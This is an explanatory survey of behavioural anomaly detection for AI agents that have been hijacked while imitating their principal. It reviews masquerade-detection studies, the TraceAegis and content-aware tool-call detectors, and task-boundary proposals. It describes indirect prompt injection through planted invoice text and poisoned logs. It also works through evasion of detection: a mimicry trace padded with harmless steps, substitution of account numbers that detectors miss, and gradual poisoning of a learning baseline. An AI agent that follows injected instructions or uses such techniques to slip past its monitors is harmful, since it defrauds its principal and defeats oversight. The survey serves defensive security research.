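# Behavioural anomaly detection when a compromised agent imitates its principal

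## How behavioural detection works and what a hijacked agent changes

Behavioural anomaly detection is a set of security methods that learn how an account, a person or a machine normally acts and raise an alarm when new activity departs from that pattern. Banks use it against payment fraud, and employers and network operators use it against intruders and dishonest staff. The methods compare new activity with a behavioural baseline, which is a statistical model of past activity. They were originally developed for human users, on the expectation that a thief with someone's password would still act differently from the password's owner.

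Agents now operate some of those accounts. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that uses tools and accounts to act for a person or organisation, its principal. An attacker who gains control of an agent gets its credentials and its place on the network, often along with a record of how the principal works, and can then act much as the principal would. Security researchers disagree about how much a baseline still helps to detect such an attacker.

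Suppose a firm's agent pays 50 supplier invoices a day. The invoices average €1,000 with a standard deviation of €200, so about €50,000 leaves the account daily and most payments fall between €800 and €1,200. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, matches it to a purchase order and instructs the bank. An attacker then gains control of the agent. The bank still receives valid instructions on behalf of a known customer, for amounts typical of that customer.

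### From events to alarms

The idea of detecting intruders by their behaviour goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper on intrusion detection. Denning reasoned that exploiting a system means using it abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) quotes this line as the founding assumption of the field. Denning's model builds statistical profiles from audit records, which are a computer's logs of who did what, and compares new activity with those profiles.

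On the invoices, the cycle runs as follows. The detector collects events: each payment, with its amount, its time and the account that receives it. From a few weeks of events it builds a profile, which for amounts can be as small as two numbers, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. It then scores each new payment x by its distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

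An invoice for €1,300 scores (1,300 − 1,000) / 200 = 1.5, and one for €1,900 scores 4.5. If the firm sets the threshold at 3 in either direction, the detector passes anything between €400 and €1,600, so it passes the first invoice and flags the second. Finally, the detector adds the payments it accepted to the history and recomputes the profile.

Working systems keep many such profiles at once. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detectors that learn what is normal for each person, device, service, job and software container, and that flag either a volume far from its mean or a pairing that has never occurred before. The second test matters for the invoices because an attacker who leaves an amount at €1,000 and changes only the receiving bank account passes the amount test, but the detector has no record of this firm paying that account. The same test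 also flags the firm's first payment to any new supplier.

Scores can also use the order of actions. Lane and Brodley (1997), in *An Application of Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection*, logged the UNIX commands of four graduate students for about four months and compared each new run of commands with the most similar run in the account owner's history. The first match adds one point to the score, and each consecutive match adds one more point than the last. After a mismatch, the next match adds one point again. Two identical runs of 12 items therefore score 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78, while six matches with mismatches between them score 6. Single runs were too noisy to judge, so they averaged the score over a window of 80 runs and accepted the window as the owner's if the average exceeded 15.

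With runs of 12 items, the detector recognised between 70% and 99% of each student's own later windows. It also accepted between 0% and 55% of another student's windows as the owner's, depending on the pairing. No one in the experiment was trying to imitate anyone else. Lane and Brodley warned that a malicious intruder might do so, even copying the owner's command shortcuts. They also warned that anomaly detection inherently misses violations that stay within normal behaviour.

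The threshold settles which errors the operator lives with. If the invoice amounts follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3 wrongly flags about 0.27% of legitimate payments, or roughly one every seven working days at 50 a day. Lowering it to 2 leaves the attacker less room, since the ceiling drops from €1,600 to €1,400, but the firm then has between two and three false alarms every day. (Real invoices tend to have a longer tail of large amounts, which makes this worse.)

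Three measures describe the result. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 payments over 20 working days, 10 of them fraudulent, and the detector flags 6 of the fraudulent payments and 3 of the legitimate ones.

| Measure | Definition | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of attacks that the detector flags | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of legitimate events that it wrongly flags | 3 of 990, or 0.3% |
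| Precision | Share of alarms that are real attacks | 6 of 9, or 67% |

Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector, and it falls steeply when attacks are rare. Recall is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. In a simulated network that Canale modelled on Google's published infrastructure, fixed attack signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. Canale therefore measures recall per attack and precision per alert, and compares detectors by the recall they reach before false alarms exceed ten a day.

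Updating the profile creates problems of its own. The research institute SRI built an early and influential detector, NIDES, which SRI says "adaptively learns what is normal" for individual users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole. NIDES updates its historical profiles daily and gives older data less and less weight, so the profile keeps up when people change jobs or projects. But the profile will also adapt to an attacker who changes behaviour gradually, and a set of SRI slides on NIDES lists "slowly moving to a new norm" among the ways to defeat it. The slides add that an impostor is harder to detect when the real user has erratic habits. In the invoice case, a standard deviation of €600 instead of €200 would raise the ceiling from €1,600 to €2,800.

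An attacker who is already present during the learning period is a worse problem, because the fraud then becomes part of the normal profile. Gates and Taylor say later researchers adopted several assumptions without much checking, including that training data is clean, that attacks are rare and that anomalies are malicious. Their criticism concerned network traffic, which they thought was too variable for Denning's premise to hold. A hijacked agent challenges the premise for a different reason, since the account's behaviour may be very regular and the attacker's may follow the same pattern.

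### What the detectors observe

Insider-threat monitoring models what each member of staff does inside an organisation's own systems and flags deviations. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the defences that need more human effort and faster reactions than people can supply. Account-takeover and payment-fraud scoring tracks logins, sessions and transactions. Intrusion detection tracks activity on computers and networks, as NIDES did.

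The European Union's authentication rules, published on EUR-Lex, require payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud, taking account of elements "typical of the payment service user" in normal use of the credentials. For the invoice firm, whatever its agent has been doing counts as typical of the user.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's guidance on logins, list the signals a service may monitor during a session: usage patterns, velocity and timing; behavioural biometrics such as typing cadence; device and browser characteristics; geolocation; and internet address. An agent that calls a bank's interface directly has no typing cadence. Its device, location and address belong to the server it runs on, and they stay the same when an attacker redirects it from within. That leaves usage patterns, velocity and timing, which whoever controls the agent can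 set.

### Three ways to take over an agent

How much of this applies depends on how the attacker got in. In credential theft, the attacker takes the agent's keys or tokens and uses them from elsewhere. NIST gives copying a private key as a standard example, and notes that someone who controls an authenticator can often masquerade as its owner. The bank's login check passes because the key is genuine, but the payments come from an unfamiliar machine, so the older signals of address and device can still help detect the theft.

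Software tampering means the attacker alters the agent's code, model, configuration or tools. The attacker does not need to steal a key. NIST describes malicious code that uses an authenticator connected to the device it runs on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites a real case in which a connector between agents and the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind copy. An agent with that connector logs in properly and sends mail it is authorised to send.

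In an instruction hijack (also called indirect prompt injection), text that the agent reads redirects it, while its software remains intact. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a notice to the agent, invisible when printed, that the supplier has changed banks. The attack works because language models have no built-in way to distinguish their principal's instructions from instructions in the material they process. Chu describes this flaw as an inversion of trust, because most implementations treat the agent's surroundings as highly trusted although they are its least trustworthy source of instructions.

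| | Credential theft | Software tampering | Instruction hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's move against the invoice agent | Copies its bank key | Alters the tool that sends payments | Plants text in an invoice |
| Key that the bank checks | Genuine, in the attacker's hands | Genuine, in the firm's hands | Genuine, in the firm's hands |
| Source of the payment | The attacker's machine | The firm's server | The firm's server |
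| Agent's software | Intact and bypassed | Altered | Intact |
| Do the account's permissions cover the payment? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom row is the same in every column because permissions are tied to the account. The firm authorised its agent to pay suppliers, and the bank has no record of which supplier the firm meant to pay this morning.

Tampering and instruction hijack sometimes overlap. For example, a malicious tool's description can contain hidden instructions that an otherwise sound agent reads and obeys. Chu still treats supply-chain tampering and injected text separately because they need different defences, namely a verified inventory of components for tampered tools and isolation of tool output for injected text.

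### The hijacked authorised agent

Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, gives the clearest definition of the threat that remains after login and permission checks have passed. The setting is high-performance computing, where researchers share large clusters and an agent commonly works under its user's own account. Li defines a hijacked authorised agent as one that does things its task did not call for because of something it read during normal work, even though the account and the agent's tool settings allow every step.

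In Li's example, an agent is investigating why a job failed in project A for a user who also belongs to project B. A poisoned log file leads the agent to read project B's data, and the operating system records only a legitimate member of project B opening a file. The agent has exceeded the authority implied by the debugging task but not that of the account. Li observes that conventional controls on such clusters seldom encode the task in a form they could enforce or audit.

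The assumptions are deliberately modest. The user launched the agent on purpose, its access is valid and correctly set up, and the attacker has no administrator rights and has not touched the model's weights. The attacker can only influence what the agent reads or receives, such as a file, a log, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Li treats any attack that begins with stolen administrator access as an ordinary access-control failure, which is a different problem. An agent with altered code or weights also falls outside these assumptions, but it can end up in the same condition, holding valid credentials and taking permitted actions that no longer serve the task.

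Li then examines what each existing control would miss. Authentication establishes who the user is, but cannot show whether an action began with the user's request or with injected text. File permissions determine which files the account may open, but not whether a file is relevant to the current job. Even a complete log of the agent's actions does not show which of them followed from the task. Harm may also come from a sequence of individually unremarkable steps, such as when one agent writes a file, a second reads protected data, and a third sends context to an approved model provider. Li's position paper measures no attack rates, so it establishes that the gap exists but not how often attackers exploit it.

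### Four positions

The oldest view, which applies Denning's to agents, holds that a hijack shows in behaviour because the attacker wants something the principal did not ask for and has to do something unusual to get it. Sceptics reply that an attacker who knows the baseline can hide the hijack with a mimicry attack, rearranging the attack until the detector accepts every step. A third camp would verify the agent separately from its user, with its own identity and with remote attestation, which is signed evidence of which software is running and in what state. A fourth would limit the agent to its task with a task boundary, an explicit statement of the data, tools, destinations and amounts the job needs.

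Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, take the fourth view, though their argument brings it close to the first. They expect user behaviour analytics to miss a hijacked agent because its workflow still looks consistent with its role. They also expect hijacked agents to "inevitably produce" behavioural violations that a monitor can catch. Both can be true because analytics compare the agent with the account's past, while their system, AEGIS, compares it with constraints derived from the present task. Suppose the invoice agent pays €1,300 to a regular supplier to whom the firm owes nothing. The payment looks normal compared with the payment history, but it violates a rule that every payment needs an open purchase order.

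Denning's followers and the sceptics disagree mostly about facts. They differ over how much an attacker can take while staying within the normal range of behaviour, and over whether real attackers bother to imitate anyone. They also differ over whether behavioural data can separate a person from that person's agent, and a sound agent from a hijacked one, with few enough false alarms for staff to follow up. Verifying the agent separately can miss a hijack carried out through its instructions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on adjusting an agent's powers while it runs, works through a case in which a trading agent's instruction context comes under suspicion although its model, tools, credentials and software configuration have not changed. A check of the software alone would find nothing wrong.

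The task boundary works only if someone can write the task down. A page would probably be enough to describe paying invoices against purchase orders. Diagnosing a failed job is harder to specify because the agent cannot know in advance which files will contain the answer. Li leaves open how users should specify a task's scope when the legitimate work is exploratory.

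## The case that a hijacked agent's behaviour reveals it

The case for behavioural detection is that the attacker wants something the principal would not hand over, and getting it takes at least one action that the principal's work did not call for, such as paying into a different bank account or opening a file that no task required. A detailed enough record should show that action.

The argument applies even to a careful attacker. Someone in control of the invoice agent can keep every payment near €1,000, pay during working hours and use a real supplier's name, but the money still has to reach an account that the attacker can draw on. If the attacker uses the supplier's real account too, the supplier gets paid and the theft fails. A dishonest supplier could keep its usual account and have the agent pay for goods nobody ordered, but a log that also covered the firm's orders could show that.

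The attacker's motive makes it very likely that a hijacked agent will behave differently from its principal in some way. Detecting the difference requires a log that records it, and the difference must also stand out from the ordinary variation in the principal's own work. Researchers first tested this kind of detection on people using someone else's account, and more recently on agents' tool calls.

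### Masqueraders who behaved as themselves

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, set up the experiment that most later work on masqueraders, people who use another person's account, reused. They logged 15,000 UNIX commands from each of about 70 people, picked 50 of the people at random as targets and used the other 20 as masqueraders. For privacy, they kept only the command names, without the arguments that would have shown what files each command acted on.

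The detectors trained on each target's first 5,000 commands. The researchers cut the rest into 100 blocks of 100 commands and inserted blocks from the masqueraders. After a clean block, an intrusion began with a probability of 1%. It then continued into each further block with a probability of 80%, so it would last five blocks on average. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up about 5% of the data, and 21 targets had none. The people running the detectors did not know where the intrusions were.

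The simplest of the six methods, called uniqueness, looks for commands that are new to the account and rare among other users. It scores a block as

x = (1/n) × Σ W_k × (1 − U_k/U) × n_k

where n is the number of commands in the block, n_k is how often command k occurs in it, and U_k is how many of the U = 50 users had used that command in the training data. The weight W_k is 1 for a command that the account's owner has never used and negative for one that the owner has. Suppose 30 of a block's 100 commands are new to the owner and familiar to 5 of the 50 users, while everyone uses the other 70. The common commands contribute nothing, because 1 − 50/50 = 0, and the score is 30 × 0.9 / 100 = 0.27. The threshold was 0.2319, so the detector raises an alarm. With 20 new commands instead of 30 the score is 0.18 and the block passes.

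| Method | What it examines | False alarms | Contaminated blocks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to the owner and rare among users | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Each step from one command to the next | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer runs of commands, or plain frequencies when many commands are unfamiliar | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How many bytes the block adds when compressed after the owner's history | 5.0% | 65.8% |
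| Sequence-Match | Lane and Brodley's comparison with runs in the owner's history | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | Whether each command is among the four most likely to come next | 2.7% | 58.9% |

Part of the spread arises because each method set its own threshold. When Schonlau and colleagues varied the thresholds, the best methods missed about 70% of contaminated blocks at a false alarm rate of 1%, and about 30% at 5%. At the 1% rate, the methods detected between 15% and 30% of intrusions in the first block, and most had detected 40% to 50% after about ten blocks.

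Recording the order of a user's commands, as well as the commands themselves, can help expose an intruder. A masquerader in user 9's account kept repeating the commands sed, ln and sh. User 9 had used all three before, so the uniqueness score stayed low. But user 9 had never gone from sed to ln or from ln to sh, and the methods that track such steps raised an alarm.

Schonlau and colleagues called their set-up a worst case because a real masquerader would probably do something odder than a colleague's normal work. In another respect it was an easy case, because the 20 masqueraders weren't imitating their targets. They had typed their commands in their own accounts while doing their own jobs, and they wanted nothing from the targets. The experiment therefore measured how well a detector can tell colleagues apart by the names of their commands, which tests the argument from motive only indirectly.

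In research first presented in 2002, Maxion and Townsend extended this work with a different classifier, naive Bayes, which is often used to sort text (*Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis*, 2004). It ignores the order of commands and estimates how probable each one is given the owner's past frequencies. It caught 61.5% of contaminated blocks at a false alarm rate of 1.3%, compared with 39.4% at 1.4% for uniqueness, which they report as a 56% improvement. They also had encouraging results with runs of only 10 commands, which would let a detector react much sooner.

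They then rearranged the data to test each user's profile against the other 49 users and find out why some people make successful masqueraders and others do not. The errors led them to "a serious flaw in this type of data" that hinders detection. A later variant of naive Bayes raised the share of contaminated blocks caught to 75% at the same false alarm rate.

### How intruders search

In *Modeling User Search Behavior for Masquerade Detection* (2011), Ben Salem and Stolfo objected that Schonlau's intrusions were random excerpts from other people's work, with no malicious purpose for a detector to pick up. They measured search behaviour instead, reasoning that people know where they keep things and look in only a few places, while an intruder has to look around. For each two-minute window of activity, their detector counts the files touched and the uses of search tools, and calculates the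 percentage of actions spent browsing folders.

In a test of whether a user's purpose shows in these measures, 60 student volunteers each spent 15 minutes at a lab computer set up to look like a colleague's. It held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information that a thief could use. One group was told to find anything that could bring financial gain and to hide what they were doing. A second group had to finish an urgent project after their own hard drive had failed. The rest were free to use the computer or leave it alone.

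The would-be thieves touched far more files than the other groups and spent more of their time browsing folders. This revealed their searching even though they used search tools only about as much as the others, apparently because they faced a penalty if discovered and most of them avoided those tools. Some also mixed in harmless actions such as checking a news site. Of all the masquerade results, this one supports the argument from motive most directly, because the groups had the same machine and files but different aims.

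The detection experiment compared the thieves with 18 other students, who had let the researchers monitor their own computers for an average of four days. After training on the first 80% of each owner's data, the detector flagged every two-minute window of the thieves' activity and 1.1% of the owners' remaining windows. A model of the same type that tracked which programs were running flagged 90.2% of the thieves' windows and 42.1% of the owners'. On Schonlau's commands, similar models flagged 95% to 99% of contaminated blocks but also over 60% of legitimate ones. The differences in accuracy evidently came mostly from the choice of what to measure.

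The 1.1% false-alarm rate is an average, and the rate varied widely between owners. Twelve of the 18 could have had a detector with no false alarms, while a few who had contributed little data had rates between 11% and 15%. At 240 windows in an eight-hour day, a 1.1% rate means two or three false alarms a day for each employee.

The comparison is also flawed because all the thieves used the lab computer, while all the owners used their own computers. The detector may therefore have partly learned to tell the computers apart, which would not help it catch an intruder on the victim's own machine.

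Other versions of this research give false positive rates of 1.4% and 0.1%, and both figures come from a single earlier experiment with 34 owners and 14 intruders. In an undated draft by Ben Salem and Stolfo, *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, the detector judged ten-second windows and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them. The authors wanted a figure comparable with Schonlau's blocks. They assumed one command every 20 seconds, so that 100 commands take roughly half an hour, and counted a half-hour as suspicious if at least two of its 180 windows were flagged. The chance of that happening to a legitimate user is

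1 − 0.999^180 − 180 × 0.001 × 0.999^179 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%. Another version of the draft leaves out the conversion and has 0.1% in its abstract.

| Version | Owners tested | What the detector judges | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 conference paper | 18 | Two minutes | 1.1% |
| Undated draft | 34 | Ten seconds | 0.1% |
| Same draft, after conversion | 34 | Half an hour | 1.4% |
| Version with Hershkop as co-author | 48 | One minute | 0.13% |

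All of them report catching 100% of the intruders' windows. The lowest false-alarm rate does not necessarily mean the fewest interruptions, because a computer that runs all week has 60,480 ten-second windows, and 0.1% of those is about 60 false alarms. The conversion to 1.4% also treats the windows as independent, but Schonlau and colleagues found that false alarms often come in long runs. If Ben Salem and Stolfo's false alarms always came in pairs, for example, nearly 9% of half-hours would contain at least one.

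A more serious weakness of the draft is that its best result depends on two measures that describe the state of the computer at least as much as the person's behaviour. With five measures of what the user was doing, the detector caught 86% of the intruders' windows at a false positive rate of 12.6%. Adding two measures of context, the number of programs and the number of document editors running, raised detection to 100% and cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, but the intruders had all used the same computer. According to the draft, the result applies only to an intruder who starts a new session. An attacker who redirects a running agent inherits its session, along with whatever was open at the time.

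### When the intruder already knows the files

The volunteers had never seen the file system before, but Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, in *Modeling User Search-Behavior for Masquerade Detection*, report that 4 of their 14 intruders started by scanning the recently opened documents or the bookmarks, and searched more widely only when that failed. If the recent documents had contained what these four wanted, they might have done little searching for a detector to notice. Ben Salem and Stolfo explicitly assume an attacker who does not know the victim's behaviour, and they leave deliberate mimicry out of scope.

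How far a hijacked agent breaks this assumption depends on how the attacker got in. A thief who copies only the agent's keys knows no more about the firm's files than the volunteers did, and would have to look around. Someone who tampers with the agent's software may also get its memory and its index of documents. In an instruction hijack, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the files, because the agent looks for them. If the agent already knows where the firm keeps its payroll, one planted sentence requesting the latest payroll file sends it straight there.

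A properly working agent may also search a great deal, unlike the owners in Ben Salem and Stolfo's study, who stood out from intruders because they searched so little. The debugging agent in Li's example could easily read dozens of logs to explain one failed job. A wide search would be normal for it, and a hijack that opened a single known file would involve less searching than usual.

The idea still has some use when the attacker wants data outside the agent's normal range. If the debugging agent has never opened project B's files, a detector that looks for new pairings of agents and data can flag the first time it does. The invoice fraud doesn't require the agent to search for data, because the attacker supplies the new bank details.

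Ben Salem and Stolfo propose using decoys against an attacker who does know the victim's habits. These are files that look valuable but that the owner has no reason to open. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) examines what makes decoys effective and how to place them among a user's own files. A decoy might well catch an agent that has been told to collect anything resembling a password, but it would be useless with an agent that routinely indexes whole folders, because that agent would open the decoy every time.

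A detector for agents therefore has to compare the agent's actions with what the job normally involves, because it cannot rely much on the intruder being unfamiliar with the system. The most convenient record of those actions is the log of tool calls.

### Checking the order and sense of tool calls

An agent acts by calling tools, and each call has a name, arguments and a response. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that reads these calls from a gateway between the agent and its tools. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which the people running a monitor often cannot get. The paper's main example is a clinic agent that looks up keywords in a patient's complaint, analyses the description and then consults one or more medical departments.

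TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels, based on traces of normal work. The keyword lookup comes before the analysis, and the analysis before any department, so they take levels 1, 2 and 3. Orthopaedics comes before psychiatry in some traces and after it in others, which suggests that their order doesn't matter, so both go on level 3. The system then cuts each trace into short units that run down through the levels. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the trace runs keywords, analysis, orthopaedics, psychiatry, and the system splits it into two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.

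A language model then turns the units into rules. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one trace and arm pain led there in another, the rule for orthopaedics accepts both.

When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and checks whether each unit has occurred before. A call to orthopaedics before the keyword lookup fails this structural check. If the structure is familiar, the system checks the content against the rules. This second check would flag an agent that sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

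The invoice agent would suit this method because it always follows the same steps in the same order. If a planted notice made it call a tool for changing a supplier's bank details before paying, that extra step would fail the structural check, provided normal traces never contained it. But if the agent put the attacker's account number into its usual payment call, the steps would pass that check. Detection would then depend on whether the rules recorded which account belongs to which supplier.

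Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that files procurement requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces followed new, malicious sequences, and the other half followed familiar sequences with something wrong in the content. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis found 96% of the abnormal clinic traces, and 97% of its alarms were correct. With GPT-OSS-120B, it found 93% of the abnormal procurement traces, and 94% of its alarms were correct. GPT-OSS-120B alone, without the profile of normal behaviour, found 49% of the abnormal procurement traces.

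Without the levels, the rules for separate departments became mixed, and GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), fell from 0.95 to 0.50 on the clinic traces. Judging by the precision and accuracy figures, TraceAegis wrongly flagged between 3% and 8% of normal traces with these two models. Half the traces in the test were attacks, so precision would be lower at a firm where attacks are rare.

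The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a working system at a technology company, where an agent looks for software vulnerabilities. An internal team planted attacks, and TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 that disturbed the sequence of calls. In one attack, the team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before running the verification step that should have come first. It also received, in place of the usual link to legitimate code, a script that opened an outside connection. TraceAegis detected both changes, although Liu and colleagues say the text contained nothing overtly malicious for a content filter to find.

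These are good results against attacks that break a routine. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who tries to keep to the routine, because the researchers created the abnormal traces by disturbing the order or the content, the two things TraceAegis checks. Both benchmark agents also follow a set workflow. An agent debugging a failed job may call its tools in a different order every time, and its traces probably would not produce stable levels.

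### What the content of the calls adds

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) investigates which part of the record of an agent's tool calls reveals an attack. The agents in the study call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Each session is represented as a graph in which every call is a point. Lines connect consecutive calls, and also connect a call to a later one whose arguments contain text from its response.

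Zavrak described the agent's tool calls in two ways. The metadata version records the name of the tool, the length of the response and a short numerical code computed from the arguments. The content version uses a language model to convert the text of the arguments and the text of the response into 384 numbers each, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Zavrak then trained classifiers on sessions labelled as normal or attacked.

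The main data set, RAS-Eval, covers 80 tasks in areas such as calendars, files and web search, with 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak tested the classifiers on tasks absent from their training data and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A graph-based neural network reached 0.64 with metadata and 0.917 with content. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 0.975 with content alone, without using the graph. It caught 93% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7% of normal sessions.

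This supports the claim that a richer record reveals more. It also suggests that many monitoring systems keep the wrong record, since a detector would do little better than guessing on logs that omit content for privacy reasons. Metadata can seem much more useful than it is if the same tasks appear in both training and testing. When Zavrak allowed this overlap, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.64 to 0.898, because the classifier had learned to recognise the tasks by their tools.

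However, the classifiers were trained on thousands of attacks, and a behavioural baseline is supposed to work from normal activity alone. Zavrak also tried training a network on normal sessions first and then on some labelled attacks. With 1% of the labels, it scored 0.547, barely better than guessing, and with more labels, the initial training on normal sessions gave no consistent advantage. TraceAegis learns its rules from normal traces only, so attack examples are not always necessary, but its agents had much more regular routines.

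On a second data set, ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost's AUROC was 0.758. It caught 64% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of normal sessions. The RAS-Eval figure may be too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the normal ones came from eight. Zavrak checked that the model could not be identified from metadata, but could not rule out that its writing style helped the classifiers.

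In one test with the graph-based network, the detector caught 87% of attacks that changed both the arguments of calls and the tools' responses, 82% of those that changed only the responses, and 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed only the arguments. The attacker feeds the false responses to the agent, whereas the arguments are part of the agent's own behaviour. Much of the detector's success may therefore come from recognising what the attacker sends in, and considerably less from the agent's behaviour.

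Zavrak's explanation is that replacing one value, such as a file path, barely alters the numbers that represent the text. Redirecting an invoice payment is the same kind of change, since only the account number differs. The detector also evaluates a session only after it has ended, when the bank may already have sent the money. Checking whether the firm has ever paid the account before could catch the substitution before payment.

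## The case that imitation defeats behavioural detection

A behavioural detector accepts any activity that fits its record of normal behaviour, and a mimicry attack exploits this. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave an exact condition for when such an attack is possible and then tried to construct one against a working detector.

### When an undetected attack exists

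Wagner and Soto describe activity as a trace, a list of actions in the order they happened. If A is the set of traces the detector accepts and M is the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal, an undetected attack is possible exactly when at least one trace is in both sets (A ∩ M ≠ ∅).

The argument from motive amounts to claiming that the detector accepts none of the ways to do the harm the attacker intends. Sceptics answer that there are usually many ways to do the same harm, and the attacker needs only one that the detector accepts.

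Suppose the invoice agent has five possible actions: read an invoice, look up a supplier's record, update that record, match the invoice to an order, and pay. The detector stores every pair of consecutive actions from a few weeks of normal work and raises an alarm at any new pair. During those weeks, the agent usually read, matched and paid, then read the next invoice. A few suppliers really changed banks in that time, and for their invoices the agent read, looked up, updated, matched and paid.

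The attacker wants the agent to replace a supplier's bank details and then pay. Any trace in which an update comes somewhere before a payment achieves this.

| Trace | In M (achieves the goal)? | In A (raises no alarm)? |
|---|---|---|
| Read, match, pay | No | Yes |
| Read, update, pay | Yes | No, because read–update and update–pay are new pairs |
| Read, look up, update, match, pay | Yes | Yes |

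The last trace is an undetected attack. It adds two harmless steps, and these make the fraud look like a real change of bank.

A program can search for such traces if A and M are regular languages. A set of traces is a regular language if a machine with a finite number of states can check any trace one action at a time. The machine for A only has to store the last action, which gives five states. The machine for M needs three: no update yet, updated but not paid, and paid. The program runs the two machines side by side, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 combinations of states, and follows every accepted pair of actions from the starting point. If it reaches a combination in which the attacker has succeeded, the path it took is an undetected attack. If it runs out of combinations first, no undetected attack exists.

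A defender could run the same search before installing the detector. The search would be much harder for a detector built on a neural network or a language model, because such a detector doesn't reduce to a small machine of this kind. The condition on A ∩ M still applies, but the attacker and the defender may both be unable to check whether it is met.

### The search against pH

Wagner and Soto tested a detector called pH, which monitors system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. It learns short sequences of calls from normal operation and slows a program down when unfamiliar sequences appear. They trained it for two days on a file server handling hundreds of large downloads and confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server.

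Their first search found no acceptable trace because three of the calls that the attack used never appeared in any sequence the profile allowed. They then changed the published attack's goal slightly, from giving the intruder an interactive session on the server to making a single harmful change to the system, which did not need those three calls. This time the program found a trace of well over 100 calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were filler.

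Wagner and Soto checked the trace against the stored profile with a separate program stricter than pH and found no mismatches, so making pH more sensitive would not have helped. However, they did not turn the trace into a working attack or run it against a protected machine. They also note that they tried one attack on one server program with one detector, which shows that the risk exists but not how large it is.

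### Ignored details and harmless filler

The pH profile contained the names of calls but not their arguments, so opening an ordinary library file and opening the password file produced the same entry. An attacker can freely set anything that a detector doesn't record. The invoice detector above has the same weakness, because an otherwise ordinary payment with a different account number still produces the trace read, match, pay.

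An attacker can also use filler to separate harmful actions that don't normally occur next to each other. Wagner and Soto found that an intruder can use nearly every system call as filler, usually by giving it an invalid argument so that it fails and has no effect. The detectors they knew of ignored whether calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto recommended recording errors as well as arguments. An agent's filler can be less conspicuous, because actions such as rereading an invoice or looking up a record succeed.

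*Masquerade mimicry attack detection* (2011) later applied the idea to profiles of people, examining how a resourceful masquerader can evade a user profile and still achieve the intended result. It also proposes a defensive algorithm that tries to identify the padding and determine whether a sufficiently anomalous attack is hidden in it. The algorithm detected these attacks considerably better than methods that did not account for mimicry, so padding does not always protect the attacker.

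### Moving the baseline

An attacker with time can also change A, by slowly shifting a baseline that keeps learning. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast this kind of poisoning can go. Their detector stores the mean of n data points and raises an alarm when a new point is further than a fixed distance r from it. The attacker, who knows the current mean, always submits a point just inside the limit, on the side where the eventual attack lies. Each point drags the mean by r/n, so after i points the mean has moved, in units of r, by

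D = i / n

In the invoice case, r is €600 and n might be 1,000 payments (20 working days). Each payment at the ceiling then raises the mean by 60 cents. After 1,000 such payments, the mean has risen from €1,000 to €1,600 and the ceiling from €1,600 to €2,200.

This assumes that the detector discards old data as new data arrives. If it keeps everything, each new point moves the mean less, and D cannot exceed ln(1 + i/n). Moving the mean by twice the distance r would then take about 6,400 payments instead of 2,000. But a profile that keeps all its data adapts slowly when the firm's real spending changes.

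The calculation also assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, the legitimate payments keep pulling the mean back. The pull grows with the distance, and it balances the attacker's push when ν = (1 − ν) × D. On average, therefore, the mean never moves further than

D = ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attacker continues. With 10% of the payments, the limit is 0.11, which raises the ceiling by €67. With half of them, it is 1, which raises the ceiling by €600.

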